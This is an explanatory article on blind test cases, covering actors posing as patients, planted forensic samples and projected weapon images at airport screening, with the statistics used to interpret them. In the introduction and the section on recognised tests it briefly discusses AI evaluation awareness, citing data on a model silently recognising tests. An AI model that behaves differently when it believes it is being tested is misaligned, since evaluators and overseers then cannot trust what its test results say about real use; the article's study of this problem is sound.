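# Blind Test Cases: Evaluating People and AI Systems That Do Not Know Whether a Case Is Real

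## What a blind synthetic case is and what it is meant to correct

A blind synthetic case, or blind case, is an invented case that a tester places in someone's ordinary work without saying that it is a test. For example, an actor might visit a clinic with a rehearsed cough, a crime laboratory might receive a bag of powder that its own quality manager prepared, or an airport scanner might add the image of a gun to its display of a real suitcase. The tester already knows the right answer and wants to find out whether the doctor, laboratory or screener reaches it during routine work. Researchers now try the same thing on AI models, some of which show evaluation awareness, meaning that they can tell a test from real use and may behave differently as a result.

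A blind synthetic case is a made-up case that arrives in the usual queue with the usual paperwork, and whoever handles it does not know that this particular case is a test. *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) describes the version that crime laboratories use. The sample goes through the same pipeline as real evidence, and the examiner learns that it was a test only after finishing the work. Examiners expect evidence to come from a police force with a request form and scene notes, so making a test look real takes some effort and requires help from someone at the force.

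Those being tested often know that some cases will be synthetic, but not which ones. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, Sylvia, Xue and colleagues (2017) sent actors with tuberculosis symptoms to rural health facilities. The doctors had already consented to such visits "at some point in the next six months", but did not know which patient would be an actor. They may therefore have taken a little more care with everybody. Because that extra care would apply to real patients and actors alike, the results can still be compared with live work (the real cases that a person or system handles in normal operation). However, the results describe people who expect an occasional test and could become less careful once the programme stops.

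In AI benchmarking, "blind" can also mean that two organisations hide information from each other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot in which outside evaluators could not see the model's internal parameters and Google could not see the evaluators' questions. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), explains how encrypted hardware keeps the questions out of later training data. The arrangement does nothing to hide from the model that the questions are a test.

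### Open tests, observation and records

The usual alternative is an open test, which the person or system taking it knows to be a test. Open tests are easy to run and to compare. A vendor can send the same sample to many laboratories and score all the answers in the same way. Open tests show what people can do when they try, and Sylvia and colleagues compared this with what people actually did. The actors received correct care, defined leniently as a referral, a chest X-ray or a sputum test, in 41% of 274 visits. When the researchers later presented the identical case to doctors as an announced role play, the rate of correct care was 45 percentage points higher. Knowing about the test doesn't explain the whole gap, because in a role play nobody pays for an X-ray and no other patients are waiting.

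Watching real work avoids invented cases and captures the real mix of easy and hard cases, but the observer knows no more about each case than the doctor does. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of antibiotics, which are right for pneumonia and wrong for a viral sore throat. An observer can count the prescriptions but can't tell how many were mistakes. Comparisons between doctors can also mislead, because very sick patients may seek out better-trained doctors and make their results look worse than they should. Sending the same actor to every doctor avoids this problem.

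Medical records are plentiful and cheap to obtain, and no observer disturbs the care they describe, but they are incomplete. Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009), in *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, collected studies that checked records against recordings, trained observers or actors. In one study, from general practices in Nottinghamshire, the records noted 31% of the conversations about smoking that an audio recording had captured, 29% of those about alcohol and 83% of the blood pressure measurements. They seldom noted anything that had not happened. A reviewer relying on those files would therefore have greatly underestimated how often the doctors discussed drinking. Records also repeat the doctor's errors. If a doctor mistakes tuberculosis for bronchitis, the file may describe bronchitis with no sign of the mistake. Kwan and colleagues report that in studies with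 actors the rate of correct diagnosis is typically below 50%, so the diagnosis in a file is a poor guide to what the patient actually had.

### Reactivity and preparation

Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that someone is watching or testing. It is also called the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone factory near Chicago where, between 1924 and 1933, researchers saw output rise among a group of closely supervised workers.

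Hand washing in hospitals gives one of the clearer measurements of how people change their behavior when they know they are being watched. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained two sets of observers at a Taiwanese hospital, one working openly and one in secret, and matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, place and time. Staff cleaned their hands on 78% of the occasions that required it when observed openly and 55% when observed secretly. The gap was larger for nurses (84% and 54%) than for physicians (68% and 57%). An infection-control team relying on the open figures would have sent the physicians for retraining, although the two groups did about equally well when observed secretly. Some of the difference between open and secret results may come from the observers themselves, since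 most of the open ones were nurses and most of the secret ones were medical students. Still, the *SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation* on hand hygiene, issued by three American professional societies, advises against using open observation to work out how often staff clean their hands in routine care.

Effects are not always this large. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 studies designed to measure reactivity, all but one from the health sciences. The studies that could be pooled gave an odds ratio of 1.17, which would raise a rate of 50% to about 54%. The five randomised trials gave an odds ratio of 1.06, with a margin of error that included no effect. The hand-washing data correspond to an odds ratio of about 3. A later meta-analysis, *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, estimated that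 15% of participants changed their behaviour on camera. McCambridge and colleagues conclude that the effect depends heavily on the task and the setting. If so, no standard downward adjustment can turn the result of an open test into an estimate of live work, so a tester who wants that estimate has reason to hide the test.

Reactivity affects the work while it is being done, but an announced test also lets a laboratory prepare beforehand, for example by assigning the sample to its best examiner or clearing an afternoon for it. Mejia and colleagues cite a 2001 study of two large state laboratories that measured lead in blood, where error rates were higher on blind samples than on declared ones. The study suggested that staff made special efforts with the samples they knew to be tests. With a blind case, staff have no test date to prepare for. The nearest counterpart for an AI model is training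 on data that contain a public benchmark's questions. The remedy there is to use new questions, whether or not the test is blind.

### Ground truth

Secret observation was enough to study hand washing because an observer can see whether a nurse used the dispenser. To tell whether a radiologist has overlooked a tumour, the tester must also know the ground truth, which is the correct answer to the case. The tester knows the ground truth of a synthetic case for certain because they built it.

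Live work reveals only some of a screener's errors. When an airport screener flags a bag, a colleague opens it and learns whether the alarm was right, but when a screener misses a knife, the bag leaves with its owner and the airport has no record of the miss. The airport can count the knives it found, but it doesn't know how many there were in total, so it can't calculate the share it found. With blind cases, the tester knows the total. If the tester plants 200 weapons and the screeners find 170, the hit rate (the share of targets found) is 85%.

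A hit rate means little by itself, since a screener who flags every bag scores 100%. It has to be read alongside the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that people wrongly flag as containing a target. To measure false alarms, a programme that plants only weapons also needs either planted harmless cases or real bags that somebody has searched.

### What blind cases leave uncorrected

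Hiding a test does not make its content representative. Actors can present only conditions they can fake, which rules out pregnancies and broken bones, and Kwan and colleagues note that nobody has yet validated the method for repeated visits to the same doctor. Actors also describe their symptoms clearly, while many real patients give confused accounts that could mislead a doctor, so blind results may overstate how well doctors perform. The number of planted cases can also distort results, because people tend to be more likely to miss targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), and each planted target makes them slightly more common.

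Blind cases also tend to be few, and adding more is hard because each one makes the others easier to spot. Sylvia and colleagues sent no more than one actor to any village clinic, reasoning that a second would significantly raise the risk of detection. Their 274 visits were enough to describe a region, but a single visit provides almost no evidence about an individual doctor. Even someone who passes 19 of 20 blind cases could, by the usual 95% margin of error, have a true pass rate anywhere from 75% to just under 100%. Scores this imprecise have poor reliability, meaning that a second round could rank the same people quite differently. Whether they predict performance on real work, known as predictive validity, is a separate question.

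People sometimes recognise a blind case as a test. Mejia and colleagues report that examiners at the Houston Forensic Science Center picked out early blind cases because the handwriting on the forms was "too neat". Another examiner spotted a planted crowbar because nobody holds a crowbar in a way that would leave the prints found on it. The share of blind cases that people recognise as tests is the recognition rate. It can be low. In three of the reports that Hrisos and colleagues reviewed, it was 3% for actors posing as patients. To judge how good a disguise is, a tester also needs the false suspicion rate, which is the share of real cases that people take for tests. A doctor who suspects every patient would have a recognition rate of 100% even if the actors were indistinguishable from real patients.

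### What a pass rate means when people recognise some of the tests

A tester who knows which cases people saw through can set those aside and look at the rest. Often only the overall share is available, for instance from an anonymous questionnaire. Call the observed pass rate o and the recognition rate d. Let a stand for the pass rate on recognised tests and u for the pass rate on unrecognised ones, which is the number the tester is after. The observed rate is a mixture of the two:

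o = d·a + (1 − d)·u

Solving for u gives

u = (o − d·a) / (1 − d)

The tester does not know a, but a pass rate has to lie between 0 and 1. Setting a = 1 credits the recognised tests with as many of the passes as possible and gives the lowest value of u. Setting a = 0 gives the highest. So

(o − d) / (1 − d) ≤ u ≤ o / (1 − d)

and because u is itself a pass rate, a lower limit below 0 becomes 0 and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1.

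If the observed pass rate, o, is 0.95 and the share of tests that people recognised, d, is 5%, then the pass rate on the unrecognised tests, u, is at least 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, and at most 0.95/0.95, or 1. The unrecognised cases therefore went well, whatever happened on the others. The lower limit falls slowly at first as d rises. It is 0.90 when people recognised half the tests, 0.75 when they recognised 80%, and 0 when d equals o, at 95%. At 99%, the formulas give a lower limit of −0.04/0.01 = −4 and an upper limit of 0.95/0.01 = 95. Since a pass rate must lie between 0 and 1, u could be anything in that range, and the observed pass rate gives no information about behaviour on cases that people took for real.

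Political scientists face the same equation when they know how a county voted and which groups live there, but not how each group voted. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, note that the equation has two unknowns for every observation, so an exact answer always requires a further assumption. Without one, researchers can only bound the answer. The survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes a 1995 result by Horowitz and Manski on contaminated data, which bounds an average as long as the contaminated share is below one. For a pass rate, those bounds can still be 0 and 1, as in the example with d = 0.99.

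Most of the time, people probably do at least as well on the tests they recognise as on those they don't. When they do, u cannot be higher than o, and the range at d = 0.05 shrinks to between 0.947 and 0.95. But a doctor who recognises an actor might cut the visit short to get back to real patients. Even an exact value of u describes only the cases that went unrecognised, which may be the better-made fakes or those given to less attentive people.

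The formula also depends on an accurate d, and a measured d is usually a lower limit, because people can notice a test without saying so. Underestimating d makes the range for u look narrower than it is. The error can be large for AI models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the British government's AI Security Institute of two versions of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus. From version 4.5 to version 4.6, the rate at which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, while the rate at which it identified a test when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. If the newer model's observed pass rate were 0.95, using 2.3% as d would put u at no less than 0.949, while using 45.5% would put it at no less than 0.908. Even 45.5% may not be the right value, since, as Donnelly and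 colleagues note, asking a model afterwards does not reveal whether it had recognised the test while it was still answering.

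## Actors sent to doctors as patients

An unannounced standardised patient is someone researchers have trained to consult a doctor about an invented illness, telling the same story each time, without the doctor knowing that the patient is acting. Medical schools also use standardised patients for teaching and exams, but the students usually know that the patient is acting. The patient need not be a professional actor, and the consultation can take place in a clinic, by telephone or online.

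### Preparing and scoring a visit

Researchers first choose an illness that is common, has an agreed treatment and leaves no visible marks. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used diabetes and angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) to study clinics in rural Sichuan. The actor playing the diabetes patient opened with "Doctor, I've been very thirsty recently" and described other symptoms only when asked. The researchers wrote those answers in advance, along with a background story and a plan for avoiding invasive tests. Two trial runs then revealed questions the script did not cover.

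The actor has to pass for one of the clinic's usual patients. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* names credibility and cost as barriers to using the method in rural areas. Meng and colleagues recruited local people who spoke the dialect, whose education and job suited the character, and who had no friends or relatives at the clinics. A medical examination ruled out real illnesses that might have confused the doctor. Ten of the 15 volunteers went on to two weeks of further training. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, trained their actors for only eight hours before sending them to practices in New Jersey. Zhao, Gillani and colleagues (2025), in *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care*, spent two months preparing theirs to visit private doctors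 in Pakistan.

Booking an actor's visit is difficult where a clinic checks identity and insurance. In New Jersey, one staff member at each practice knew about the study, made the appointments and ensured that the practice would see a patient without insurance. After each visit, they gave the researchers the doctor's notes and blanked out the false record to keep it out of the practice's bills and quality statistics. The doctors had agreed to see four actors over 18 months but did not know when they would come. Meng and colleagues obtained consent about four weeks before the visits, on the same six-month terms as Sylvia and colleagues.

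Many actors carry a hidden audio recorder, because memory alone is a poor basis for scoring. In Sichuan, actors asked for a diagnosis if the doctor didn't offer one. Straight after the visit, each actor met an investigator, filled in a questionnaire and checked it against the recording. If something had gone wrong, the actor had to go back into the clinic and correct it, which may have made the doctor suspicious. The researchers then scored the visit against a checklist drawn from national guidelines. The diabetes checklist had 29 questions and tests, nine of them essential. The researchers also judged the diagnosis and treatment against criteria fixed beforehand.

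### How many actors doctors recognise

In most studies, doctors rarely recognize the actors, but the rate depends on when and how the researchers ask. Hrisos and colleagues found a rate of 3% in three reports, but this is probably a single result, because all three describe 20 randomly chosen doctors at two clinics and 160 visits.

Before their main study, Zhao and colleagues ran a separate trial to measure how often doctors recognised the actors. They told 44 doctors that someone posing as a patient would come within the next two months, and asked them to write down the name and date of anyone they suspected. Three to four weeks after the visits, the lead researcher called on the doctors to collect their suspicions. The doctors had identified 3.6% of the actors. They recognised none of those who described only a cough and a fever, but 4 of the 38 (10.5%) whose story suggested drug-resistant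 tuberculosis. One script can therefore be much less convincing than the rest even when the average recognition rate is low. The main study covered 3,321 visits to other doctors, who had received no warning and so had less reason to be suspicious.

A recognition rate of zero can mean that nobody asked the doctors whether they suspected an actor. For *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, Song, Gong and colleagues (2024) arranged 594 written online consultations with Chinese doctors in July and August 2022. They counted the recognition rate as 0 because no doctor voiced suspicion. In 273 consultations the doctor gave no diagnosis, prescription or referral, and some of those doctors could have had unspoken doubts. A low rate is still plausible, because a patient who only types and sends pictures gives the doctor few clues that they are acting.

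In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008) had actors telephone 17 out-of-hours medical centres in the Netherlands. After a year of calls, they asked each centre by letter whether it had noticed any actors. Here too, no centre reported noticing one, but a centre could easily answer no even if one of its call handlers had once been suspicious.

After each visit, Schwartz and colleagues emailed the doctor to reveal that an actor had come and to ask whether the doctor had thought the patient was real. Of 217 visits, doctors said they had suspected an actor in 19 and believed the patient was real in 73, and they did not reply about the other 125. The recognition rate is therefore 9% if every doctor who did not reply was fooled and 21% if the replies are typical. Because the rate is so uncertain, the mixture formula gives only wide limits for performance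 on unrecognised visits. The researchers found that suspicion made no significant difference to doctors' scores, although 19 visits are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Zabar, Hanley and colleagues (2014), in *Unannounced standardized patients*, report a higher detection rate among residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty. At a large city clinic in New York, an average of 22% of residents said that they had detected the actor. Most had worked it out after the visit, often by talking to other residents, so the share who knew during the visit was lower than 22%. Learning the truth afterwards could not have changed how they treated that actor, but the conversations could have put colleagues on their guard against the next actor with the same story.

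Asking participants to report suspicions as they arise avoids much of this confusion. In *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices*, pharmacists were asked to telephone the researchers whenever they suspected that a customer was a simulated patient, giving the date, the time and the drug dispensed. The researchers could then remove recognised visits from the results. Calls about genuine customers would also show how often pharmacists were wrongly suspicious, which is unknown in the other studies.

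### What doctors know and what they do

Doctors may treat patients badly because they don't know the right treatment or because they know it but don't use it. To distinguish these causes, Meng and colleagues compared an open role play with a blind visit, as Sylvia and colleagues had done for tuberculosis. An interviewer played the patient in the open test, and a month later an actor brought the same case to the clinic. For each illness, they compared 94 results from actor visits with results from the open test.

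| | Diabetes, open test | Diabetes, actor | Angina, open test | Angina, actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential questions and tests covered | 42% | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| Correct diagnosis | 95% | 80% | 17% | 20% |
| Correct diagnosis, naming type 2 | 30% | 4% | – | – |
| Correct treatment overall | 34% | 34% | 73% | 60% |
| Correct drug, if the doctor gave one | 95% | 52% | 37% | 15% |
| Harmful drug (diabetes) or antibiotic (angina), if the doctor gave a drug | 3% | 38% | 11% | 25% |

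The largest differences were in prescribing for diabetes. In the open test, doctors prescribed drugs in 77 of the 94 cases, including a correct drug in 73. With the actors, they prescribed drugs in only 42 cases, including a correct drug in 22 and a harmful one in 16. The doctors evidently knew more about treating diabetes than they applied with the actors.

Some of the gap may come from differences between the two tests. In the open test, a doctor could ask for an examination, get a scripted response from the interviewer and carry on. The actors avoided invasive tests, so their visits ended when a doctor asked for one. A careful doctor who wanted a blood test before prescribing would therefore count as having prescribed nothing. The type 2 figures may also exaggerate the problem, because a doctor who tells a patient he has diabetes may not name the type. These differences don't readily explain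 the harmful drugs. Meng and colleagues suggest that profit may explain some of the unnecessary antibiotics given for angina, and that doctors may also prescribe them as a precaution when they can't rule out an infection.

Doctors diagnosed angina correctly in 17% of open tests and 20% of actor visits, a difference well within chance. Meng and colleagues conclude that poor care, more than poor knowledge, is the main constraint on quality, which fits their diabetes results better than their angina results. Even if every doctor had done with the actor exactly what they did in the open test, more than four in five angina patients would have left without the right diagnosis. For diabetes, a health service might look at what stops doctors from using what they know, but for angina it would also need to teach them how to diagnose it.

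Zhao and colleagues wrote four tuberculosis cases, with different amounts of evidence, to see where doctors went wrong. Doctors handled 36% of visits correctly when the patient had only a cough and a fever, and 57% when the patient brought a positive laboratory test. The share fell to 20% when the patient had left an earlier course of treatment unfinished, which should have made doctors consider drug resistance. Any one of the four cases alone would have given a misleading picture of tuberculosis care.

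A good score can also be misleading. Derkx and colleagues wrote three pairs of cases that differed in only one answer. In one pair, a parent rang about a five-year-old who had been vomiting and asked about giving him paracetamol. If the call handler asked about a head injury, the parent in one case said no, while the parent in the other remembered that the boy had fallen that afternoon and had a swelling on the back of his head. The first boy could stay at home, but the second needed to see a doctor that evening.

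Call handlers gave the right advice to 96% of the callers whose child had not fallen and 2% of those whose child had. The results were the same for an adult with a nosebleed, where the dangerous version involved unexplained bruises. For an adult with a fever, where the hidden fact was irregular use of malaria tablets, the call handlers were right 94% of the time in the harmless version and 22% in the dangerous one. On average they asked only 21% of the questions that a panel of doctors considered obligatory. They told nearly everyone to stay at home, which was correct for the harmless cases, so a study with only those cases would have found the service excellent.

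### What happened and what the doctor wrote down

Schwartz and colleagues compared the hidden recordings with doctors' notes. They classed a task as undocumented if it was on the recording but not in the note, and as fictitious if it was in the note but they could not hear it on the recording. The rate of fictitious entries was 18% during the first visits, though some of these entries may have been true, because an audio recording can miss a silent examination. In the Nottinghamshire practices, by contrast, records had rarely mentioned anything that did not happen. The study of 20 doctors reviewed by Hrisos and colleagues had results closer to New Jersey's. Depending on the kind of action, doctors recorded between 19% and 36% of the actions that the actors said had not taken place.

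Of the 64 doctors and nurse practitioners at the participating New Jersey practices, 59 had volunteered. After two visits, each volunteer received a report on their performance and a coaching call from a physician. Two more actors then visited. The share of recommended actions that the volunteers carried out rose from 46% to 56%, and the rate of fictitious entries fell to 16%. Most of the improvement was in a few areas. Proper advice on quitting smoking rose from 24% to 58%, and recognition of depression from 52% to 70%. The volunteers got no better at finding out why a diabetic patient was not taking medication or at persuading a reluctant patient to have cancer screening.

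The researchers did not send actors to a comparison group of doctors who had received no feedback, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the coaching. The volunteer doctors had also learned what was on the actors' checklists. A doctor who knows that smoking advice counts may give it to anyone who could be an actor, which also benefits real patients if doctors can't tell who is acting.

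To look for an effect on real patients, the researchers compared insurance claims from the 14 participating practice groups with those from 14 similar groups. Costs rose in both sets of groups, but a year after the starting period, the average claim for a diabetes visit had risen by $93 less in the participating groups than in the others, and for a depression visit by $167 less. The average claim for a smoking-related visit had risen by $127 more, which the researchers had expected to see if doctors were offering more help with quitting.

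The diabetes result is hard to credit to the actors. The researchers had predicted that costs would fall because doctors would get better at helping patients take their medication, but the actors' visits showed no such improvement. Doctors discovered why the actor was not taking the medication in 59% of cases before feedback and 60% afterwards, and addressed the problem in 51% before and 50% afterwards. Claims for cancer screening also rose faster in the participating groups for a time, although doctors handled reluctant actors no better than before. Total claims for the conditions studied rose from $17 million to $49 million within nine months across both sets of practices. Changes in insurance rules or membership may explain much of that rise, and could also explain a difference between volunteers and other practices. The claims are compatible with better care for real patients, but they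 are weak evidence that the feedback caused it.

### Trainees and emergencies

Zabar and colleagues also used the actors sent to the residents to assess the rest of the clinic. Across 60 visits, the medical assistants asked for the patient's name in 5% and checked for depression in 15%. No actor saw a medical assistant wash their hands. None of the assistants reported recognising an actor, although they knew that some would come during the year. In response, the clinic tried to improve hand washing and get staff to wear visible name tags. A supervisor sitting in on a resident's consultation would have missed much of this, because the problems began before the patient reached the consulting room.

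No actor can fake a cardiac arrest in an emergency department, so training programmes test resuscitation in open simulations. A resident who does well in a simulation might not do as well with a dying patient and an anxious family in the room. In *Simulation versus real-world performance*, Weersink, Hall and colleagues (2019) used the same tool to score emergency residents in simulated examinations and in the emergency department. The tool produces an entrustment score, which is a judgement of how far a supervisor could trust the resident with the task.

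Comparing performance in simulation with performance in reality requires raters who agree with each other, and in the simulated examinations they often did not. *Simulation versus real-world performance* compares live and blind scores for four cases. On one case the live average was 3.87 and the blind average 2.93, while on another the blind average was higher, at 4.07 against 3.57. If two ways of rating the same simulation can differ by almost a point, a similar gap between simulation and reality may be due more to the raters than to the residents. An actor's checklist avoids part of this difficulty because it records whether the doctor did specific things, but it can't easily capture whether someone led a team well.

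### Where the method stops

An actor's body can contradict the symptoms they describe. Zhao and colleagues point out that the actors playing their tuberculosis patients had none of the crackling sounds that a doctor might hear through a stethoscope. The test can therefore penalise doctors who listen carefully, because the absence of these sounds gives them a reason to doubt the diagnosis that the checklist requires.

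Most actors are also new patients who come only once, although the psychologist David Rosenhan's pseudopatients, who were admitted to psychiatric hospitals, stayed much longer. The method therefore does not measure how well family doctors use what they know from earlier visits, for example that a patient seldom complains or often forgets tablets. It also cannot test a plan that takes more than one appointment. If a doctor tries a simple remedy and asks the patient to return in a week, the actor does not come back. Nor can the researchers observe whether the treatment would have worked. Zhao and colleagues could not tell what doctors who ordered a chest X-ray would have done after seeing it.

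The need for simple illnesses probably makes the results too favourable. Meng and colleagues chose two that they considered easy to diagnose, and expect doctors to do worse with complicated ones. Relying on volunteers may also make the results too favourable. The New Jersey practices had all agreed to join, and 5 of their 64 clinicians still declined to take part. Clinicians who refuse may want to hide poor care, or may just be too busy.

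Derkx and colleagues estimated that 21 calls to a centre, three for each of seven cases, would give a reliability coefficient of 0.9, meaning that about nine tenths of the variation in average scores would reflect real differences between centres. Different staff answered the calls, so this figure applies to centres and can't be used to rank individual staff. In New Jersey, two further visits to a doctor, with feedback and coaching, cost about $700. At that rate, if assessing an individual doctor took 21 visits, it would cost more than $7,000 per doctor.

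### Consent and deception

An actor lies to a doctor who is trying to help, and the doctor may resent it. Alinier and Oriot (2022), in *Simulation-based education*, defend some deception in training health workers. Learners agree beforehand to treat a scenario as if it were real, and what they learn should help them with later patients. In a debriefing afterward, the teacher can explain what was hidden and why, and anyone who feels tricked can say so.

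This defence works best for an open simulation, where learners know that the patient is not real and only the details of the scenario are secret. In a blind visit, the doctor may have consented months earlier and doesn't know that the consent applies to the person in the room. Alinier and Oriot themselves say that people can feel deceived when there is no immediate consent, and they give the unannounced actor as an example. Schwartz and colleagues partly answered this objection. Their doctors knew how many actors to expect, learned about each one by email soon afterwards, and discussed the results with a coach.

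Song and colleagues did not ask doctors for consent, because doctors who knew about the study might have behaved differently. In Pakistan, two ethics committees waived consent for the main study because a warning might change how doctors behaved or lead some to refuse, leaving an unrepresentative sample. Refusals were uncommon when researchers asked out-of-hours centres in the Netherlands. Of the 105 centres, 98 gave permission, although it came from the centre and not from each call handler. The risk of refusal therefore seems a weaker reason for skipping consent than the risk of altered behaviour. Researchers who skip consent have to justify the study by its benefit to patients and by what they tell doctors afterwards.

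It is harder to tell doctors what they are consenting to when the study concerns prejudice. *Incognito standardized patients for studying healthcare stigma* describes a design that randomly varies the actors' personal attributes to see whether health workers treat some kinds of patient worse than others. Doctors who know this purpose can guard against the behaviour the researchers want to measure. But doctors who agreed only to a general quality check may feel that they never agreed to a test of their prejudices.

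The doctor's consent also does not cover other patients. At least one other patient was waiting during about nine in ten of the visits in Pakistan, and every minute the doctor spent with the actor lengthened that wait. A short script and a small number of visits reduce the delay.

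## Images of weapons added to airport X-rays

Threat image projection is software that adds an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners, the airport security officers who check these images, should react as they would to a real weapon. Once an airport has the software, another test costs almost nothing, whereas sending an actor to a doctor costs hundreds of dollars. A screener may face several hundred tests a year, so researchers can work out how many blind cases it takes to judge one person, which is seldom possible in studies of doctors.

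The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it back to at least 1964, when Broadbent described it as a common suggestion for people who watch radar screens or inspect factory goods. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)* (Fobes and McAnulty, 1995) sets out how the US Federal Aviation Administration would try it with baggage screeners.

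### How a projected weapon reaches the screen

The software needs a library of weapon pictures. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied a European airport with two types of X-ray machine, each with its own library of about 1,000 pictures. At least 600 pictures in each library showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other forbidden items. Each library showed every weapon from four angles, so it held about 250 weapons. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the pictures each year.

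During a shift, the software selects a passenger's bag, takes a picture from the library and inserts it at a random position in the bag's image. It did this to 2.9% of bags at the airport in the study, and the usual range is 1% to 4%. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the software had added one. If it had, the picture disappears and the screener has to check the bag again. If it hadn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a third message, which reports a miss if the screener doesn't respond within a set time.

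Each screener logs in under a personal code, so the software can calculate an individual hit rate, usually over half a year. At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate is below the required minimum must take extra training and pass a test on X-ray images before they can go back to screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

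Screeners know that the software is running but not which X-ray images it will alter. A study with actors ends, but screeners see projected weapons for as long as they have the job, so any extra care the projections cause is part of normal work. Airports want that care, and they also use the projections to counter the prevalence effect and to give screeners feedback, which real bags almost never provide.

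A screener who notices a gun on the screen can be nearly certain that it is a test, because real guns are so rare. This does little harm to the score, because the software only measures whether the screener noticed the gun, but the screener must not know in advance which bag contains it. If a doctor became that certain that a patient was an actor, it could spoil the rest of the visit.

### How many images it takes to rank screeners

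Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 projected images that 728 screeners saw between July 2015 and June 2019. They first wanted to know whether a screener's hit rate was reliable or mostly reflected luck, such as a run of easy images. They used a standard model in which an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error e. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors, and

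reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of e)

At a reliability of 0.7, for example, chance accounts for 30% of the variation in scores.

Nobody can observe the true scores, so the researchers estimated reliability by splitting each screener's results in half. They ordered the images by time, paired each one with the next, and randomly sent one image from each pair to each half, so a screener who improved during the period would improve in both halves. They then calculated each screener's hit rate in each half and measured how closely the two rates correlated across screeners. They repeated the random split 10,000 times and averaged the results.

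This gives the reliability of half the images, which is lower than that of the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ that of the longer one. The formula assumes that all the items measure the same ability and that their errors are independent. Projected images might not meet these conditions, because the same gun can be easy to see in one bag and almost invisible in another. Buser and colleagues therefore calculated the reliability directly for halves of 5 to 50 images, and the results closely matched the formula's predictions from halves of 25.

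In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7. To find out how many more a reliability of 0.9 requires, we can solve the formula for k:

k = r₂·(1 − r₁) / (r₁·(1 − r₂)) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 3.86

The test has to be 3.86 times as long, or about 360 images (Buser and colleagues, using unrounded figures, give 357). The same formula run in reverse gives a single projected image a reliability of only about 0.02.

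The reliability an airport needs depends on how it uses the scores. Buser and colleagues cite a common recommendation of 0.7 for comparing groups or getting a first indication, and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining. The average screener saw 345 images per half-year, but many saw far fewer, partly because they also worked in other areas. Even in the first half-year, when a reliability of 0.8 required the fewest images, a quarter of screeners saw too few to reach it.

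An airport can also use the reliability to calculate a margin of error for one person's score. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by the square root of (1 − reliability). If scores have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and a reliability of 0.7, the standard error is 6 × √0.3, or about 3.3 points, and the 95% margin is about 6.4 points either way. A screener who scored 72% might have a true hit rate anywhere from 66% to 78%. If the minimum were 75%, the airport could easily retrain someone who had been shown difficult images but not a weaker colleague who had been shown easier ones.

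### When nearly everyone scores well

The number of images needed roughly doubled over the four years.

| | Images for reliability of 0.7 | Images for 0.8 | Images for 0.9 | Screeners with too few images for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 | 25% |
| Fifth half-year | 112 | 191 | 429 | 21% |
| Eighth half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 | 82% |

In the eighth half-year, no screener saw the 728 images needed for a reliability of 0.9. The number needed was probably so high because of a ceiling effect, which occurs when so many people score near the maximum that the test can no longer be used to distinguish them. The average hit rate stayed below 90% for the first five half-years and then rose further. Random error shrank as scores rose, but the differences between screeners shrank faster, so chance accounted for a larger share of the remaining differences in scores.

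Hofer and Schwaninger had suspected the same problem twenty years earlier. In their data, the reliability of scores never exceeded 0.58 for cabin bags but was above 0.7 for hold luggage. Hit rates for cabin bags were high, which left little room for scores to differ. The system for hold luggage also differed in showing complete images of packed suitcases, which staff could check for quality beforehand.

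Scores may have risen because screeners gained experience, received better training or were better suited to the job when they were hired. Screeners may also have learned to recognize the images in the library. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) includes an earlier draft of the study, which described this familiarity as "perhaps more likely" than a real improvement in detection. The published article leaves the question open because the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

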